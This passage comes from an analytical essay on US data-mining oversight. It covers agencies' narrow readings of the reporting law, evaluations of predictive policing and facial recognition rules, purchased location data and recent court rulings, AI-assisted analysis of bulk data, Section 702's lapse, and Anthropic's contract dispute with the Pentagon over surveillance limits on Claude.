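ODNI leaves out link analysis because it starts from a known person, and that reason is legally sound. Feingold himself called searches based on a particular person's details "a traditional investigative technique". EPIC wants to change the rule but accepts that reporting every such search would be a heavy burden, given the number of individual investigations, and could expose those still under way.

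Privacy is a relatively weak reason to exempt searches that start with a suspect's name. An analyst who enters the name can collect information on everyone that person has emailed, and most of those people may have done nothing wrong. If everyone has 100 contacts and none of them overlap, following the links for two steps brings in about 10,000 people.

ODNI also voluntarily describes a practice that is harder to exclude from the reporting requirement. Its National Counterterrorism Center sometimes receives general warnings that don't identify a specific threat. Analysts then search the data using parameters based on what they know about the people behind similar past threats and about how terrorists communicate and travel. This sounds much like DARPA's plan to turn imagined attacks into patterns. ODNI justifies the exclusion by quoting its explanation of link analysis, but that explanation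 does not fit a search that begins without a known suspect. Its best argument is probably that the parameters are inputs associated with a specific "group of individuals", such as a terrorist organisation. If that argument holds, an agency could avoid reporting almost any pattern by deriving it from the habits of a known group.

The CIA at one time filed no reports. In 2013 a spokeswoman told The Huffington Post that the agency "did not have any reportable activities under the Act". Mary Ellen Callahan, who had overseen the DHS reports as the department's chief privacy officer, called this reading of the law "inconsistent with common understandings of data mining". The CIA's position has since changed, at least in form, as its website lists a data mining report for 2022, dated August 2023.

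### How the Justice Department read "predictive"

The Justice Department narrowed the definition in another way. Its report covering January 2008 to September 2009 reached Congress in December 2011, with an apology for the delay. Brinkmann, a lawyer at the department, released the report to Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists in September 2014, more than three years after Aftergood had asked for the latest report (Brinkmann 2014).

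The department took "predictive" to mean that a search must try to predict future crime, so it did not count programmes for solving past crimes. Feingold's speech supports this reading, since he described data mining as an attempt to predict future events. But this reading leaves out searches that intrude on just as many people. Suppose the police search the location records of every phone in a city to find one that was near three bank robberies. They have no suspect and are looking for a pattern, but on the department's reading the search would not count as data mining.

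The distinction is also hard to apply. Banks must file reports on suspicious transactions, and the department counted the FBI's analysis of them as data mining because past patterns might suggest future crime. Local groups led by federal prosecutors reviewed the same kind of bank reports. They might, for example, list everyone in an area who had made five transactions totalling more than $250,000 in a year. The department decided that this work was generally not data mining because it was "retrospective in nature".

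The department found four initiatives that met the definition and listed nine FBI initiatives that did not, including the Investigative Data Warehouse, a large store of records that agents could search. It discussed one qualifying FBI initiative openly and put the others in a classified annex. It did give useful detail on some work, such as Project SeaHawk. That project, run by federal prosecutors in South Carolina, compared ships heading for the state's ports with patterns drawn from earlier smuggling and extremist cases, and checked every crew member, manager and owner. The department counted this as data mining even though the checks involved named people, so it did not always read the definition as narrowly as it could have.

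### EPIC's criticisms

EPIC reviewed 29 reports, most of them from DHS and ODNI, and concluded that agencies treat the Act as optional. Its most convincing evidence is that ODNI applied the definition inconsistently. In 2010 ODNI exempted Catalyst, a project to analyse information held by different agencies, on the ground that it could not match patterns, although pattern matching is only one kind of pattern-based analysis. In 2016 and 2017 it exempted the Mercury programme, which looked for changes in communications before events such as terrorist attacks, on the ground that Mercury did not identify anyone. The Act requires the pattern to indicate activity by some "individual or individuals", but it does not require the software to name them. ODNI exempted the video research programme on similar grounds in 2017 and 2018, then reported it as data mining in 2019, although its description of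 the programme had barely changed.

EPIC also found that many of the reports had too little detail to be useful. ODNI's reports were typically about ten pages long, and DHS's were more than sixty. ODNI did not discuss its data sources at all in 2010 and 2011, and in 2018 it copied a description from the year before, including a typing error. At least five of ODNI's reports did not discuss whether the programmes worked. DHS covered the effectiveness of one investigative system in two sentences, calling it "helpful". The Act requires agencies to explain what makes a pattern suspicious, and DHS often answered that it used rules based on intelligence.

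Some of this criticism is too harsh on ODNI. The office included most of its programmes voluntarily, and the law requires the seven topics only for programmes that meet its definition. If ODNI was right that a programme was exempt, even a short description was more than the law required. The criticism of DHS is fairer, because DHS accepted that the programmes it reported were covered.

EPIC had even less success with agencies that had published nothing. The FBI told EPIC, in response to a records request, that it had found no data mining reports, and EPIC lost its appeal. EPIC concludes that the FBI never created any and may have failed to report even to Congress. But the Justice Department's report covers the FBI's initiatives and mentions an earlier report from December 2008, which weakens this conclusion. The FBI may have had no reports of its own because the department reported on its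 behalf, at least in those years.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) would neither confirm nor deny that it had any reports, arguing in May 2025 that admitting they existed would reveal where it was using its investigative resources. That argument is hard to reconcile with a law that requires agencies to publish such reports and lets them put the sensitive parts in an annex. EPIC won an appeal, but by November 2025 the DEA had not given a new answer.

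### EPIC's proposed amendments

EPIC recommends four changes to the Act. The most ambitious would extend it to subject-based searches that may intrude on someone's privacy when the agency lacks enough evidence for a warrant. This would cover the AI summary of one person's location data and much link analysis. It might also cover much routine police work, because investigators usually look people up before they have that much evidence. Congress could reduce the burden by asking for a description of each programme instead of each search, as the Act already does for pattern-based work.

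Another change would add definitions, examples and technical background to the Act, so that agencies had less room to invent their own tests. EPIC would also require any agency that sends Congress a confidential annex to disclose that the annex exists and describe its programmes in general terms. Some agencies, including DHS and the CIA, already do this. The change would take little effort and would help outsiders distinguish an agency that reports in secret from one that does not report.

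Finally, EPIC wants a way to enforce the Act, such as restricting money for data mining when an agency fails to report adequately. Congress had made a similar threat in the Wyden amendment, and DARPA delivered its report on TIA on the last day allowed. That is only one case, but Congress waited years for the Justice Department's report. Threatening funding would do less to make agencies report programmes they believe the definition does not cover, unless someone outside the agency could decide whether they were right.

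## Limits on predictive policing, facial recognition and AI analysis of bulk data

A funding ban and a reporting duty both depend on someone identifying the programme to be defunded or described. Lawmakers can instead restrict a use. For example, they can forbid the police to use software to identify faces in a crowd, regardless of which office runs the software or what it is called.

An outright ban is the easiest rule to check, because any use breaks it. But it forbids uses that most people would accept, and lawmakers come under pressure to repeal it when crime rises. A warrant requirement lets a judge decide whether the evidence justifies each search. It suits searches for a known suspect better than pattern-based searches, since the police cannot show grounds for suspecting everyone whose records they search. Lawmakers can also have a council or a senior official approve each technology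 or each use, which is flexible but only as strict as the people giving approval. Whichever rule they choose, lawmakers must decide which agencies it binds and whether those agencies may use results from another agency or a company.

### Predictive policing in Chicago and Plainfield

In 2013 the Chicago police tested the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The algorithm relied heavily on whether someone had been arrested alongside people who were later killed. Police commanders were supposed to use the list to intervene early.

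*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and modelled the trend in the city's homicides. It found no detectable effect of being listed on a person's chance of being shot or killed, or of the pilot on homicides. Only three of the 405 homicide victims in the period studied had been on the list. But listed people were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because officers looking for suspects had started with the list.

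The study was not a randomised trial, so an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain the extra arrests. It also tested the prediction and the police response together. Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names, and even a perfect list would save nobody if the police did not act on it. The department replied that it had since improved the algorithm, and the department went on to score almost 400,000 people.

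Plainfield, New Jersey, used software from Geolitica, formerly PredPol, to forecast where crimes would happen. Sankin and Mattu (2023), in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, compared 23,631 of the software's predictions from 2018 with crimes reported to the police. They included only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, so a patrol could not have deterred the predicted crime. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

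A forecast of serious crime in a small area during a single shift will usually be wrong, because such crime, like terrorism, is rare. A fairer test is to compare the software with a human analyst, as Mohler and colleagues (2015) did in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*. Their algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, and patrols that followed it in Los Angeles reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. This is the best evidence for the police's argument that forecasts help them use scarce patrols well, although two of the researchers, including Mohler, had co-founded PredPol.

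No law ended the programmes in Chicago or Los Angeles. Chicago dropped its risk scores in November 2019. Two months later, its inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable and that the police department, which had relied on federal grants, had no long-term plan for maintaining them. Critics had attacked the scores for years, but funding problems and poor quality seem to explain their end at least as well as the criticism does. Los Angeles gave up PredPol in April 2020. Its police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, while activists who had campaigned against the software claimed a victory. In Plainfield, which paid $20,500 for the first year, a police captain told Sankin and Mattu that officers had rarely used the software, if at all.

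Federal agencies still use predictive policing. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing from two civil liberties groups, cites an Associated Press investigation of a Customs and Border Protection programme that analyses drivers' journeys and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. A city's ban on predictive policing would not stop this programme, because city ordinances do not bind federal agencies.

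### Facial recognition in San Francisco and New Orleans

San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in May 2019. The ordinance also forbids them to use "any information obtained from" the technology, so the police cannot get around the ban by asking a neighbouring force to run a search. *These cities bar facial recognition tech* (MacMillan, 2024) reports that San Francisco officers had nonetheless made at least five such requests since the ban, none of which produced a match. The department acknowledged that the requests broke the rule.

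The same ordinance required approval from the city's Board of Supervisors for most other surveillance technology. Voters weakened that requirement in March 2024 by letting the police try a new technology for up to a year before seeking approval.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 but loosened the ban in July 2022, when violent crime was rising and the police were short of officers. The new rule let detectives submit a suspect's image to a state centre when investigating a violent crime, and required them to report these searches to the council. Politico reported in 2023 that the centre ran 15 searches in the first year. Nine found no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and the police made one arrest.

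Meanwhile Project NOLA, a private non-profit organisation, was running a facial recognition network that the council had not authorised. It had more than 200 cameras, many on private property, and its software compared passers-by with a watch list and sent alerts to officers' phones. MacMillan and Schaffer (2025), in *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras*, found that the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests since early 2023 and that the police had left them out of their reports to the council. The police superintendent paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 to check whether they were lawful. Project NOLA kept its cameras running, and its staff could still phone or text officers about people they had spotted.

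New Orleans regulated facial recognition searches that detectives requested, which left room to argue about whether its rule covered alerts they received without asking. San Francisco's rule would have covered those alerts, because it bars police from using results obtained through someone else's system. Both rules apply to city departments, so neither stops a private group from scanning faces.

The police argue that facial recognition turns otherwise useless footage into leads, and that officers must find other evidence before arresting anyone. Project NOLA, for example, helped to find one of the ten men who escaped from the New Orleans jail in May 2025. But officers do not always look for other evidence. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed not to make arrests based on facial recognition alone.

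Congress has passed no general law on police use of facial recognition or predictive policing, so the rules depend largely on the state or city. Montana, for instance, requires a warrant for most facial recognition searches, while many places have no specific rule.

### The European Union's bans and their exceptions

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Chicago's list would probably have been illegal if officers had relied on the scores alone, but a department could defend a similar system by having an officer review other evidence. Plainfield's software would generally be outside the ban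 because it assessed places rather than people.

The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

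Even where Article 5 allows an exception to its ban, a country must first pass a law allowing the use, and the police need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the results.

It also addresses the gap that New Orleans left open, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police. But the ban covers only live identification, and looser rules elsewhere in the Act govern searches of recorded footage. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have stopped a European intelligence agency from building something like TIA.

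### Buying data that would otherwise need a warrant

Phone apps collect their users' locations and often sell them to brokers, who combine them with other records and sell the results to customers that include government agencies. According to the ACLU and CDT filing, the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from phones in the United States and requires only internal approval to search it. Other military bodies, including the NSA, have bought records of internet traffic that can reveal which websites people visit. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence said in 2022 that the government "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had the same effect.

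The Fourth Amendment applies when an agency compels a company to hand over location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Court decided on 29 June 2026, concerned a search without a suspect. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, the police obtained a "geofence" warrant that made Google look for every user who had been nearby. Google first supplied anonymous location data, the police narrowed down the devices, and Google then identified a few of their owners. This was a pattern-based search, with the time and place of the robbery as the pattern.

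The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining such data is a search even if it covers only a few hours. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the Court left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026), so it is still unclear how far a warrant can authorise a search through many innocent people's locations.

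Agencies maintain that these rulings do not apply when they buy the data, because a broker sells it willingly. Neither case involved a purchase, so the Court has not rejected that argument, and for now agencies can often buy data they would need a warrant to demand. Kagan's reasoning weakens the argument, though. If people keep their privacy rights in data held by Google, it is hard to see why they should lose them when an app sells the same information.

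### What language models add

Large language models make purchased data more revealing. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, older systems mostly linked records by a shared identifier, such as a phone number. A language model can also identify people from what they write and how they write it. In recent studies, models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews that researchers had anonymized. Language models can also analyze messages and reports directly, whereas analysts once had to sort them into categories first.

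An analyst can therefore start with a trait and ask for everyone who has it. Just Security's example is asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement. TIA's analysts would have had to spell out such a pattern as a series of transactions. The AI's answers may be wrong and still sound convincing. In one study, five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%.

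AI analysis also undermines rules that assume an analyst searches for a specific person. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes limits on searching intercepted messages for Americans, which apply when an analyst enters an identifier such as an email address. A model asked who is organising a protest could name an American without anyone entering that person's details, and without leaving the usual record for auditors. It might also identify someone whose name the agency had removed from a report. Agencies could program their systems to log and block such answers, but the existing rules were not written with AI models in mind.

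A 2024 policy lets each intelligence agency decide which of its purchased datasets are sensitive and what safeguards those datasets need. President Joe Biden added rules on AI in national security the same year, but President Trump rescinded them on 5 June 2026. The replacement requires agencies to respect privacy law but does not specify how they should ensure compliance.

The Just Security essays do not mention TIA, though Brookings does when discussing the merging of federal databases. The essays cite the NSA's phone records programme and the files the Army kept on at least 100,000 Americans during the Vietnam War, and conclude that the military could again use its intelligence powers against domestic opponents.

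### Where Section 702 and the data-purchase bills stand

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collected messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant.

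Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly issued its latest one-year approval in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government will generally have to show probable cause for each target. The lapse does not affect the NSA's separate bulk collection overseas under a presidential order.

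Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds suggested attaching the renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favours acting now because he expects "a very different 702" next year. On 12 November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

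The main dispute is over searches for Americans' messages. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it has already lawfully collected, as the FBI needs none to see a suspect's tax returns. But taxpayers send their returns to the government, while an American's emails end up in the database only because the other person in the exchange was a target. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Having fewer searches makes a warrant rule more practical, though supporters of the current system can also cite the drop as evidence that internal controls work.

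A warrant rule for Section 702 would not by itself stop agencies from buying data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred them from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. Similar bills, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, were pending in mid-2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

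### Anthropic's refusal

With the law unsettled, Anthropic tried to set its own limits on how the government used its language model, Claude. The Pentagon had been using Claude on classified systems under terms that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" clauses in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before the deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

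The Pentagon argued that the restriction was unnecessary and that a supplier should not impose it. Spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

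Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Both sides could say they opposed mass surveillance while disagreeing about what the term covered. If analysing purchased data does not count as mass surveillance, the Pentagon's assurance does not cover much of what worried Anthropic.

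In early March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and the department began removing it from its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had acted under separate laws, and has had mixed results:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked measures against Anthropic |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the supply-chain designation during the case |
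| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld Claude's exclusion under a 2018 procurement law, 2–1 |

*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the August ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September decision, and the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the case would settle only how the government may treat the company, not what the Pentagon may do with other models.

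### Whether a supplier can do what Congress did

Anthropic's terms were in some ways stricter than existing law, because they could cover analysis of data the government had bought lawfully. They took effect without a vote, but they applied only to Claude. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their technology on classified networks for lawful purposes. Section 8131, by contrast, banned spending on any successor to TIA in any agency, so the Pentagon could not have avoided the ban by changing contractors.

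OpenAI says its agreement also bans mass domestic surveillance. If every leading supplier insisted on such a ban and defined it to include purchased data, it could have a considerable effect. But the government could still use older software or published models that anyone can run. A supplier may also be unable to tell how analysts use its model on a classified network, whereas congressional committees can demand classified briefings.

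Not everyone wants companies to have this power. Thayer objects that it limits the military's lawful choices. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, supports Anthropic's right to refuse but argues that people's privacy should depend on laws passed by Congress rather than on companies' decisions. Anthropic could drop its restriction in its next contract without a public vote.
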